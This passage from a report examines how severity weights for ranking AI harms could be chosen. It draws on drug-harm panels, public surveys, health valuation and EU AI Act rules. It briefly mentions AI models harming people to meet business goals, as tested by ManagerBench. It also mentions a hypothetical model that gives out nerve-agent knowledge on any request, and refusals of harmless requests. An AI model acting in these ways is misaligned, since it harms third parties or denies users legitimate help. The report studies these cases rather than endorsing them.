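| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

The totals had almost no relation to how strictly British law controlled each drug, with a correlation of 0.04.

The new scores also spread the drugs much further apart. The most harmful drug scored about three times as much as the least harmful in the 2007 ranking, which averaged levels from 0 to 3, and about 14 times as much in 2010. The criteria and weights changed too, so the scale may not explain the whole difference, but averaging ratings on a scale with only a few levels tends to push scores together. This may be one reason the top five AI risks in the Delphi study are within 0.05 points of one another.

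### How secure was alcohol's first place?

Nutt and colleagues tested how far the weights would have to change before another drug ranked first. Crack would rank first if harm to users had nearly 70% of the total weight instead of 46%. Heroin would rank first if the weight on either kind of death rose by more than 15 points. They conclude that the ranking is very stable.

Those changes look smaller as ratios. The panel's 46% gives harm to users 0.85 times the weight of harm to others, and crack takes the lead when that ratio reaches about 2.25, or about 2.6 times the panel's figure. The two official disability weights for blindness differed by a factor of 3, so a disagreement of that size between careful studies isn't unusual. The order of heroin and crack is much less secure, because on the rounded scores crack moves ahead once harm to users has about 53% of the weight.

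Most of the reported tests changed a single weight or group of weights. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that several modest changes combined could also shift the ranking substantially.

Some of the panel's scores could be checked against data. For five drugs, the toxicity scores correlated with death statistics at 0.98 and 0.99, and the dependence scores correlated with an American survey at 0.95. Nutt and colleagues say no objective data can validate the weights in the same way. They still think experts working towards consensus are the best people to set them, and they planned to try the exercise with other experts and the general public.

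Other expert panels have produced broadly similar rankings. The 2010 scores correlated at 0.80 and 0.84 with those of a Dutch panel. According to *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments*, a comparison of drug users and doctors, most expert studies put alcohol first, while users tend to put it slightly lower. But *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, a survey of 101 German addiction specialists, found a correlation of only 0.73 with a European panel from 2014. The Germans considered alcohol and cannabis less harmful than that panel had.

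The agreement is also less independent than it looks. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* points out that most follow-up studies used the same criteria with small changes. If the original list left out an important harm or counted one twice, later panels probably repeated the mistake.

### The critics and Nutt's reply

In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argue that no panel could have produced a satisfactory ranking of this kind. One of their objections is that the weights are value judgements. When the panel gave toxic deaths 80% of the weight of other drug-related deaths, the figure reflected how much the panel cared about those deaths rather than how many there were. The public can't simply delegate that judgement to scientists, because scientists' values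 may differ from the electorate's.

Their most damaging criticism is that the panel mostly measured harm to users per person, but harm to others for the whole country. Tobacco scored 26 and GHB, a party drug, scored 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only 50,000 GHB users. The panel considered the two drugs equally harmful to each user, so the 170-fold difference in the number of users affected only the harm-to-others part of the score.

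The resulting total combines harm per user with harm to the whole country, so it measures neither. Alcohol ranks first only because of its score for harm to others, which rises with the number of drinkers, so a per-user ranking might well put it lower. An AI ranking would have the same flaw if it counted some harms as failures per conversation and others as national totals, then added them together.

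Caulkins and colleagues also object to adding the criteria together. A substance that is addictive but otherwise harmless would be of little concern, and so would a deadly poison that nobody wants to take. A substance that is both addictive and deadly is far worse than the sum of the two. Some AI risks probably combine in the same way. A model that has the knowledge to make a nerve agent and answers every request is much more dangerous than one that has the knowledge but never reveals it, or one that answers every request but has no knowledge of chemistry. Adding separate scores for knowledge and compliance can't fully capture that difference, whatever weights are used.

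Another objection is that a drug's harm depends on policy as well as chemistry. For example, small illegal laboratories cause much of the pollution from methamphetamine, and legalisation would remove that harm while perhaps increasing others. A government therefore needs to know how harm would change under a different law, which a ranking of drugs under the present law doesn't show.

They recommend replacing the ranking with a table that has a row for each drug under each policy and a column for each kind of harm. Politicians could then see that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little organ damage, while tobacco kills few by overdose but does a lot of organ damage, and decide for themselves how to weigh the two harms.

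Nutt replied under the title "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), he accepted that the method was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". He pointed out that drug laws already reduce each drug's harms to a single position on a scale, so politicians are used to working with a single measure. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, supported him, arguing that existing policy largely ignored the evidence and that even a flawed ranking would improve it. The critics answered that if the public struggles to understand several dimensions, that difficulty should be overcome and does not justify using only one.

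Nutt is right that someone has to combine the harms, since a law must put each drug in some category. But the need for a decision doesn't show that the panel chose the right weights, or justify mixing harm per user with harm to the country. The panel could have avoided that mixing and still given each drug a single score. Because it published its weights and the separate scores, readers can at least substitute their own weights. For example, tripling the panel's weight on harm to users relative to harm to others puts crack first and alcohol second.

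## Weights from the public and from people exposed to the harm

The critics of the British drug ranking argued that scientists' values may differ from the electorate's. Researchers can check this by asking the public how bad various harms are. Several teams have done this for AI, but they mostly collected ratings of risk or harmfulness rather than severity weights. Weights have to be derived from those ratings, and the result depends a lot on how the researchers asked the questions.

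### Risk and benefit in Germany

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to 100%.

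They then used regression to find the formula that best predicts each person's overall rating of AI from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit:

overall value = constant + risk weight × perceived risk + benefit weight × perceived benefit

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Benefit weight | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Constant | −0.036 | −0.101 |
| Average perceived risk | 34.7% | 19.3% |
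| Average perceived benefit | −5.2% | 15.3% |
| Average overall value | −19.7% | −4.0% |

The public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts give it about a third as much. The two risk weights differ by about 2.5 standard errors, so the difference is probably real.

But the public is more negative about AI than the experts because it sees more risk and less benefit, not because it weights them differently. If we put the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' formula, the overall value is −20.1%, almost the same as the public's actual −19.7%. The experts' smaller weight on risk makes the result less negative, but their lower constant cancels that out.

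These weights are inferred, because nobody asked the participants how much risk should count. A stated weight is a person's answer to a direct question, such as when the drug panel compared one harm with another. The inferred weights here describe a pattern across people, in which those who see more risk in AI tend to rate it lower overall, and may not match how any individual weighs risk. People might also rate AI as risky and useless because they already dislike it. Among the public, perceived risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, which fits that explanation and makes the two weights harder to separate.

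Inferred weights have an advantage because people may be unable to put a number on a trade-off they make all the time. But these weights compare risk with benefit, while a safety ranking has to compare one harm with another. "Risk" in the survey also mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

The experts were also younger than the public (median age 36.5 versus 51) and more often men (78% versus 48%). *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper on the German public, reports that age and gender affect attitudes to AI, though less among people who feel readier to use technology. Some of the difference in weights may therefore come from age or gender rather than expertise.

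### What makes a request seem harmful

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked about harm more directly. They had 100 Americans, recruited online, rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers gave one example for each end of the scale. A question about today's weather in Seattle was a 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders was a 100. Participants rated everything else according to their own values, whereas the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had levels defined in deaths and dollars.

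To get many borderline prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and used an algorithm to pick a varied set with most prompts near the middle. People disagreed most about prompts from the middle to the fairly harmful part of the range. One example asked which objects academic papers on self-harm mention most often, which could be a student's question or a dangerous one.

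The content of a prompt predicted its ratings much better than the rater's traits did. Features such as the kind of harm explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to combine. People gave higher ratings to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime. Psychological and social harm predicted lower ratings once the model accounted for the other features. Weights based on these ratings might therefore give little importance to a chatbot that slowly distorts someone's beliefs.

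Raters who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, as did frequent users of social media. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Some traits also had very small effects on how people reacted to particular harms. For example, political affiliation affected how much a rating rose when the harm was to children.

People often disagree in their ratings. Li and colleagues showed 100 of one person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and had it predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. People therefore have consistent personal standards that their age, education and politics mostly don't explain. A small panel could miss much of the disagreement even if it matches the population on those traits.

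The online toxicity result is some of the only evidence on how people exposed to an AI-related harm would weight it. They might rate it higher because they know what it is like, or because they are more alert to it. In health measurement, exposure can have the opposite effect. Schneider gives the example of health states that the public considers worse than death but the people living in them usually don't. So people exposed to a harm could weight it higher or lower than the public does, depending on the harm.

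### When a 3 means different things

Turning ratings into weights also requires different people to use the scale in a similar way. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested this on AI-generated images that people had rated from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The raters belonged to 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Separate raters had labeled each image as safe or unsafe, following written guidelines.

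The researchers measured how well raters told safe images from unsafe ones, and how consistently they used each higher score for images that were more likely to be unsafe. Latinx and East Asian groups did about as well as others on the first measure when compared with the guideline-based labels, but worst on the second. For East Asian raters as a whole, the chance that the guidelines counted an image as unsafe didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3.

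If an evaluator gives a score of 3 ten times the weight of a score of 1, the weighting would, for some groups, magnify a difference that isn't in the guidelines. That difference might still be real to the people in those groups, since the guidelines are only one view of what is harmful.

The results changed when Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of the guidelines. Black groups then had the lowest agreement on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd's judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised people notice, and that the guidelines may cover those harms better. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, higher scores from religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters were less closely tied to what the rest of the crowd considered more toxic.

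Averaging everyone's scores would produce weights close to the majority's, even for harms aimed at a minority. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups that disagree with the reference. They recommend looking at the items behind the disagreement, because the statistics don't show why a group rates something differently.

### Fines for harmful posts in eight countries

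An older survey of social media users shows how much the answer format matters. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person saw a random half of 66 kinds of harmful content.

For each kind, participants named the fine they would give the person who posted it and the amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any number. They also rated how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale.

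In the United States, respondents judged imagery of child exploitation the worst content and "engagement abuse", such as clickbait, the mildest. Child exploitation scored 1.9 times as high on the five-point scale (4.68 against 2.48) and almost 15 times as high on the money questions. If two AI models would tie when child exploitation was weighted five times as heavily as engagement abuse, the five-point ratings and the money answers would rank them in opposite orders.

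The ratio of 1.9 depends on how the scale is numbered. If the scale started at 0 instead of 1 for "not at all upsetting", the same answers would give a ratio of 2.5.

Letting people answer with any number avoids the ceiling of a five-point scale, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, can hide large differences. But the 15 isn't a severity weight either. To make currencies and people comparable, they rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 550,000. Someone whose fines ran from $10 to $1,000 would therefore have the same lowest and highest scores as someone whose fines ran from $500 to $1,000, even though the first person thinks the worst post deserves 100 times the fine of the mildest and the second thinks it deserves twice the fine. The rescaling removed these ratios, which a severity weight needs. A fine also reflects how much the poster is to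 blame, which is separate from how much harm the post does.

The order of the harms is more informative, and it varied between countries. Correlations between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Countries mostly agreed on the most and least severe content and disagreed about the content in between. The ranks for sexualising minors and for showing self-injury each differed by as many as 45 places between countries. Egyptians considered intimate images of adults shared without consent relatively severe, while Americans considered them relatively mild.

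Some of the variation between countries is noise, because each kind of content received only about 100 ratings per country. The survey also dates from 2021 and covers posts by people rather than answers from AI models. Still, the differences are large enough that using one set of weights for every country would misrepresent many users.

### The same advice for different users

A single weight per harm category can also fail within one country, because the same mistake hurts some people more than others. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about health and personal finance. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question without any information about the user. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation, chronic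 illness and access to help.

An OpenAI model, o3, then rated every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a user profile and then for particular users. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability.

Users often mention something about themselves when they ask for advice, so the researchers also added up to five personal facts to the questions. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, but ratings with the full profile were still about a point lower than ratings without it. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts users said they would be most likely to share.

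Kempermann and colleagues used a language model as the rater and didn't check its ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is very plausible, since losing $1,000 to bad financial advice is annoying for someone with savings but could lead to eviction for someone without any.

The ratings combine severity with likelihood and with how well the answer guards against harm, so they don't show that severity alone changed. For a ranking this hardly matters, because expected harm depends on both. Suppose an error has weight 1 for most users and weight 20 for the 10% who are vulnerable. The average weight is 2.9. Now compare two models:

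| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors affecting most users | 90 | 60 |
| Errors affecting vulnerable users | 10 | 20 |
| Total with a single weight of 2.9 | 290 | 232 |
| Total with weights of 1 and 20 | 290 | 460 |

Y looks safer with the average weight, but X is safer with separate weights. A single weight per harm category works only if the same proportion of every model's errors affects vulnerable users. Otherwise, evaluators need a weight for each combination of harm and type of user.

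### Large numbers of victims

People's answers become much less reliable when the harm is a catastrophe, partly because people are insensitive to numbers. *Pseudoinefficacy* describes an experiment in which people rated a programme that saved two lives a year more favourably when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. *Frozen by stress* describes another in which people would donate a similar amount to save one panda or four when the presentation was emotional.

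Each extra life saved adds to the value people place on a rescue, but adds less as the number of lives grows, according to *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. If the value grew with the square root of the number of lives, for example, a disaster with a million deaths would count only 1,000 times as much as a single death. A safety score based on such answers would then give the disaster a thousandth of its proportional weight. The Dutch limits for industrial accidents instead weight large accidents more than proportionally.

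In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before reducing that risk should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Other participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

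Neither answer is close to proportional to the number of people at risk. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. On a proportional view, even someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should make extinction the top priority at a probability of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The median of 9.5% is 760 times as high.

Small changes to a question can also change whether people seem to prioritise preventing extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 63% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Two of the experiments asked nearly the same question on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue) to 3 (strongly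 prioritise preventing extinction), but their control groups averaged 0.54 and −0.68.

The format affects probability estimates even more. The median American in two of these surveys put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%. In another survey, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then completed "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million. The answer format alone could therefore change an expected-harm score by a factor of almost a million if the score took both its probabilities and its weights from the public.

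### Is extinction more than twice as bad as near-extinction?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to make a comparison, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that is close to assigning a severity weight. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

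If near-extinction has weight 1, the first difference is 1 and the second is the weight of extinction minus 1, so the second is greater only if extinction has a weight above 2. Counting deaths alone would give extinction a weight of 1.25. Someone who also counts all the future people who could have lived might give it a weight of thousands or more.

The researchers tested several versions of the question on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, with each person seeing one version. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found the second difference greater:

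| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the basic question focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. They designed the zebra and sterility versions to make the immediate suffering less prominent. These versions mostly raised the share as predicted, though the sterility result in the United States wasn't quite statistically significant.

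A happy future is new information, and it makes sense to consider extinction worse if it would prevent one. The effect of the reminder is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the answers as weights, because it shows that many people's first answers were evidently not settled views. The reminder doubled the share in both countries, even though it mostly spells out what the basic question already implies, that survivors could recover and that extinction leaves no future.

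People who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause gave very different answers. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found the second difference greater on the basic question. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. These respondents may have thought about the question more carefully, or they may have joined because they already held this view.

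### Errors or values?

One could respond that the public's answers express values, which experts have no business correcting. Someone may believe that we owe more to people alive now than to people who might never exist. They could then think extinction is terrible because billions of people die, but only somewhat worse than a catastrophe that kills 80% of them. Philosophers disagree about this, so giving extinction a low weight isn't a mistake in the same sense as an arithmetic error.

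There is some evidence for this defence. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the reasoning behind expected-harm scores. Most passed the practice trials, and the researchers then told them to apply the method. Their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training (−0.69 and −0.68). If people gave extinction a low priority only because they had never learned the method, the training should have raised that priority. The researchers suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering, or may use rules that don't depend on expected value. But they also say participants may not have known how to apply the training to extinction.

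Brauner and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study of nanotechnology, in which the gap between experts and the public reflected value judgements as well as differences in knowledge.

The defence is strong for questions about what matters, such as whether future people count or whether psychological harm is less bad than physical harm, but weak when the same person would give incompatible answers to two versions of one question. Few people who had seen both versions would say that saving two lives is worth less because 1,698 other people are also in danger. Asking people to compare both versions and revise their answers is a reasonable way to separate values from errors. The question about the city was a partial version of this, and the median answer fell by half, so the original 20% was probably not a considered judgement for many people. But their priorities hardly changed, which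 suggests that the priorities depend on something other than the percentages people gave.

Even after the reminder about the long term, most Americans still didn't find extinction more than twice as bad as near-extinction. This is better evidence of what people value than the answers to the basic question, but it only shows whether the weight is above or below 2.

### Public weights in a model ranking

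No published ranking of AI models appears to use numerical severity weights elicited from the public. The closest example is *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models acting as managers would harm people to meet a business goal. Twenty-five people rated how harmful a sample of the choices seemed, and the main results left out scenarios from any type of harm or industry with ratings close to neutral. The ratings therefore acted as weights of 1 or 0, so a minor injury counted the same as an eviction if both were included.

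An evaluator could fairly easily try a ranking with finer public weights. The seed prompts for PluriHarms came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, which already has refusal rates for many models. The evaluator could average the public's ratings for each category and use the averages as weights. But a category with an average of 80 would count only twice as much as one with an average of 40, and not even a request for help starting a pandemic could count more than a request for help trafficking children. The ranking would probably change little, mostly because the rating scale stops at 100.

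## Who should choose the weights

Experts, the public, people who have suffered a harm, developers, regulators and buyers all have some claim to choose severity weights, but for different reasons. Someone who has lost their savings to a fraudster knows how bad fraud is, while a regulator has the authority to make decisions that bind other people. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, argue that the debate about health weights has often confused these two kinds of reason. The people who can judge most accurately how bad a condition is may not be the people who should decide health policy.

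### Experts

The case for having experts choose the weights is that how bad a failure is depends on its consequences, such as how many people die or how long an illness lasts, and that experts know more about those consequences than anyone else.

Both premises are plausible, and for some harms they are nearly enough. In the earlier comparison of severe diarrhoea with death, duration accounted for almost all of the 7,400-fold difference in severity, and doctors can estimate duration much better than survey respondents can.

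Experts can estimate the consequences of two harms, but this doesn't settle their relative weights when the harms have no common unit. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a poison would kill, and a fraud investigator can estimate how much money victims would lose, but neither has special knowledge of how many emptied savings accounts are as bad as one death. It therefore makes sense for experts to estimate consequences in deaths, years of illness and dollars, and for someone else to decide how to trade these against one another. Even then, experts influence the weights by choosing which consequences to mention. For example, the first description of deafness left out difficulty communicating.

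### People who have suffered the harm

The main reason to ask people with experience is that a description always leaves something out. Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles on whether patients or the general public should assign values to health conditions, and found 16 arguments for patients and 19 for the public. The most common argument for patients was that they know what their condition is like. Healthy people tend to focus on what people lose to a condition and overlook the parts of life it doesn't affect. They also underestimate how well people adapt.

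However, adaptation can distort a patient's judgement as well as inform it. Some people learn new skills or take up different activities, while others lower their expectations or forget what full health was like. In one argument for using the public's values, the example is a happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom but still lacks freedom. The same problem arises with some AI harms. A user whom a chatbot has gradually convinced of a conspiracy theory may feel fine, so weights from such users would make distorted beliefs look almost harmless.

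Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients' experience is probably the most accurate source overall, because patients are better informed about their own condition. They don't consider this conclusive, and they compared patients only with the public, not with experts or politicians.

Patients don't always rate their condition as milder than the public does. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that people who have had mental health problems give them more weight, relative to physical problems, than the public does. This could matter for chatbots, since the Americans surveyed for PluriHarms gave psychological harm relatively low ratings.

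It is also hard to find enough people who have experienced severe harms. Brazier and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the health states in a standard questionnaire each apply to at most 0.02% of the population. Finding 200 people in one such state would mean screening at least a million. The people most affected by a condition may also be the least able or willing to take part, which would make the condition look milder than it is. Severe harms from AI models may be rarer still, and researchers cannot interview people who died from them.

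### When the harm falls on someone else

In the health debate, the patient both has the condition and benefits from the treatment. With AI, one person often gets the benefit and another suffers the harm. A fraudster uses a model to write convincing emails, for example, and a pensioner who has never used the model loses money. The health arguments don't all survive this change:

| Argument about health | Does it apply to third-party harms from AI? |
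|---|---|
| Patients know what the condition is like | Yes, if "patients" means surviving victims rather than users |
| The public underestimates adaptation | Partly, for lasting harms that people survive |
| The people most affected should count most | Yes, but they are often not the users |
| Those who pay should decide | No, because users pay and others suffer the harm |
| Patients have a vested interest | Yes, but users' interest is in low weights |
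| People should choose without knowing their own position | Yes, and the argument is stronger |

The argument that people who pay should have a say in the weights is popular in health because taxpayers or insurance members fund most treatment. Helgesson and colleagues consider payment irrelevant to accuracy, since people don't learn how bad a disease is by paying for its treatment. For AI, payment also fails to establish a right to choose the weights. If it did, a fraudster who subscribed to a model would be entitled to help decide how much fraud counts. The argument still has some force when a government buys a model with public money.

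Vested interests give more reason to distrust AI users' weights for third-party harms than patients' weights for their own illnesses. Patients could exaggerate how bad their condition is to get more funding for treatment, but they often rate it as less bad than the public does, as Helgesson and colleagues point out. An AI user who finds refusals annoying gains from a low weight on harms to strangers and loses nothing when those harms occur.

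Choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance" removes that temptation. In this thought experiment, people pick a rule without knowing what position they will have under it. They might turn out to be the user who wants fewer refusals or the person whom a stalker finds with the model's help, so they have a reason to take both seriously. But the thought experiment doesn't produce a number, and real survey respondents know whether they use chatbots.

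### The public and regulators

The best argument for letting the public choose the weights is that AI models expose people to risks they never agreed to. If people should have a say in risks that others impose on them, and nearly everyone is exposed to some risk from AI, then nearly everyone should have a say in the weights.

This is a good argument for public influence but a weaker one for using survey answers as weights. The thousand people on a survey panel are unelected, and the earlier evidence on extinction shows how much their answers depend on the question. A majority could also give little weight to a harm that mostly affects a minority. Brazier and colleagues add that people may want to be involved in decisions about healthcare without wanting to value health conditions themselves.

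Brazier and colleagues favour informing members of the public before asking them, as a compromise. They describe a review that found 14 studies of this approach. In one later experiment, people listened to recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted to rheumatoid arthritis, and afterwards rated the condition as less bad. In another study, 15 people valued 41 health states five times over six months. Discussing the states as a group didn't significantly change their answers, though they found the discussion reassuring.

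Information can therefore change people's answers, but it is hard to show that it improves them. The main evidence of improvement in these studies is that the public's values moved closer to patients' values, which is an improvement only if the patients were right. Whoever picks the recordings also influences the result. A survey that played interviews with fraud victims but not with people whom a model had wrongly refused to help would probably produce a high weight on fraud.

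A regulator can use evidence from experts, victims and surveys, and then has to defend its decision in court and to elected politicians. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle use democratic processes to set the level of AI risk that society accepts, as they do in other high-risk industries. This idea has some support among specialists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

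The objection to letting regulators choose the weights is partly practical. When the Commission published the EU's code of practice in 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety rules warned that the EU's AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI. An official weight would also apply to every model, so a mistake would affect the whole market. And a regulator that promotes its own country's AI industry may not be much more neutral than the companies.

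### Developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They have the usage logs needed to estimate exposure, can run tests that outsiders can't, and can respond quickly to a new kind of failure. They also have a reason to take severe harms seriously, because a scandal or lawsuit could cost them a lot.

But most of that knowledge is about how often failures happen. It doesn't help developers judge how many insults are as bad as one suicide, and they have an interest in the answer. In the earlier example with four models, a weight of 3 on severe harms puts C first, 24 puts D first and 333 puts A first. All three weights have precedents: 3 is the number of the severe level on a three-level scale, 24 comes from NOHARM and 333 comes from American road statistics. Three of the four developers could therefore cite a precedent for a weight that puts their own model first.

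A developer that sets the weights can favour its own model without being dishonest. If it has worked hard on preventing self-harm, it will think self-harm is important, and its model will probably do well there. Developers should therefore supply data on exposure and failure rates, and someone without a stake in the ranking should set the weights.

### Who decides now in the EU

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the choice of severity weights to developers. *Article 3* defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but gives no formula for combining them. The Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that these call for qualitative judgement.

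The details are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. According to the copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models make the main decisions in three steps:

1. They estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a probability range combined with a range of damage in euros.
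2. They define their own risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level.
3. They explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method to the AI Office.

These acceptance criteria involve the same kind of judgement as severity weights. To decide whether its overall risk is acceptable, a company needs some way to consider a cyberattack and a biological weapon together, and under the code each company chooses its own method. Two companies could both comply while treating the same danger very differently. Surveys of ordinary people appear in the code only as one example of how a company might gather information.

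The rules are more specific about who is responsible inside each company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, analyses the requirement to assign four roles: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the process works. Assigning these roles makes it easier to find out who approved a decision, but it doesn't determine how much risk that person may approve.

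Companies have mostly not specified how much risk they accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

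The AI Office can challenge these choices. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But a value judgement is hard to challenge when it looks like a technical detail. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. Choosing to overestimate a danger rather than miss it is defensible, but OpenAI's report doesn't distinguish this choice from a technical one.

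Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, and that companies state what they chose at each point and why. Severity weights would fit on that list. Disclosure wouldn't stop a company from choosing weights that suit it, but the Office could see which companies' choices consistently differ from the others'. Even the evidence is currently difficult to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, and recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model would help someone cause biological harm.

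### Letting each buyer choose

A single set of weights can't suit every use of a model. A bank and a school have different users, and the same bad advice does more harm to some people than to others. Deployers usually know their users better than a regulator does, which is a good reason to let deployers set their own weights.

In 2021, researchers at Facebook built Dynaboard, a leaderboard that let visitors set the weights on a language model's accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness, and changed the ranking accordingly. Most of these weights balance quality against speed and memory use rather than one harm against another, but the same design would work for severity weights. MIT's website on AI risks gives visitors a simpler choice between two orderings.

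Buyers may not know what weight they want. Many would keep the default, so whoever sets it would determine most buyers' rankings. Showing buyers the break-even weight, at which two systems tie, is probably more helpful than giving them a slider. If that weight is 50, a hospital manager who can't say exactly how many mild errors are as bad as a severe one may still be confident that the number is more than 50.

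The more serious problem is again that buyers who choose their own weights may neglect harm to third parties. Suppose a marketing firm is choosing between models A and B. B causes fewer minor harms but more severe ones, and the break-even weight is 50. The minor harms are rude replies to the firm's own staff, and the severe harms are cases where a model helps someone stalk a stranger. The staff will complain about the rude replies, but the firm may never hear from the stranger. If it follows its own interests, it will give stalking a weight below 50 and buy B.

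A regulator could deal with this by setting minimum weights for harms to outsiders and letting buyers choose any weights above them. With a minimum of 60, the firm would have to rank A as safer. It could still decide how much weight to give rude replies relative to, say, factual errors that only its own staff would see.

### Publishing separate scores

Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by publishing a score for each harm and no total. Separate scores work well for diagnosis. Reynolds records task success, compliance and visible risk separately because a response can complete the task but break the rules, or follow the rules but refuse a harmless request. These failures need different fixes. He also treats disagreement between graders as a possible sign of a bad question instead of averaging it away as noise.

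Separate scores are also enough for a buyer when one model dominates another. Otherwise, the buyer still has to weigh the harms.

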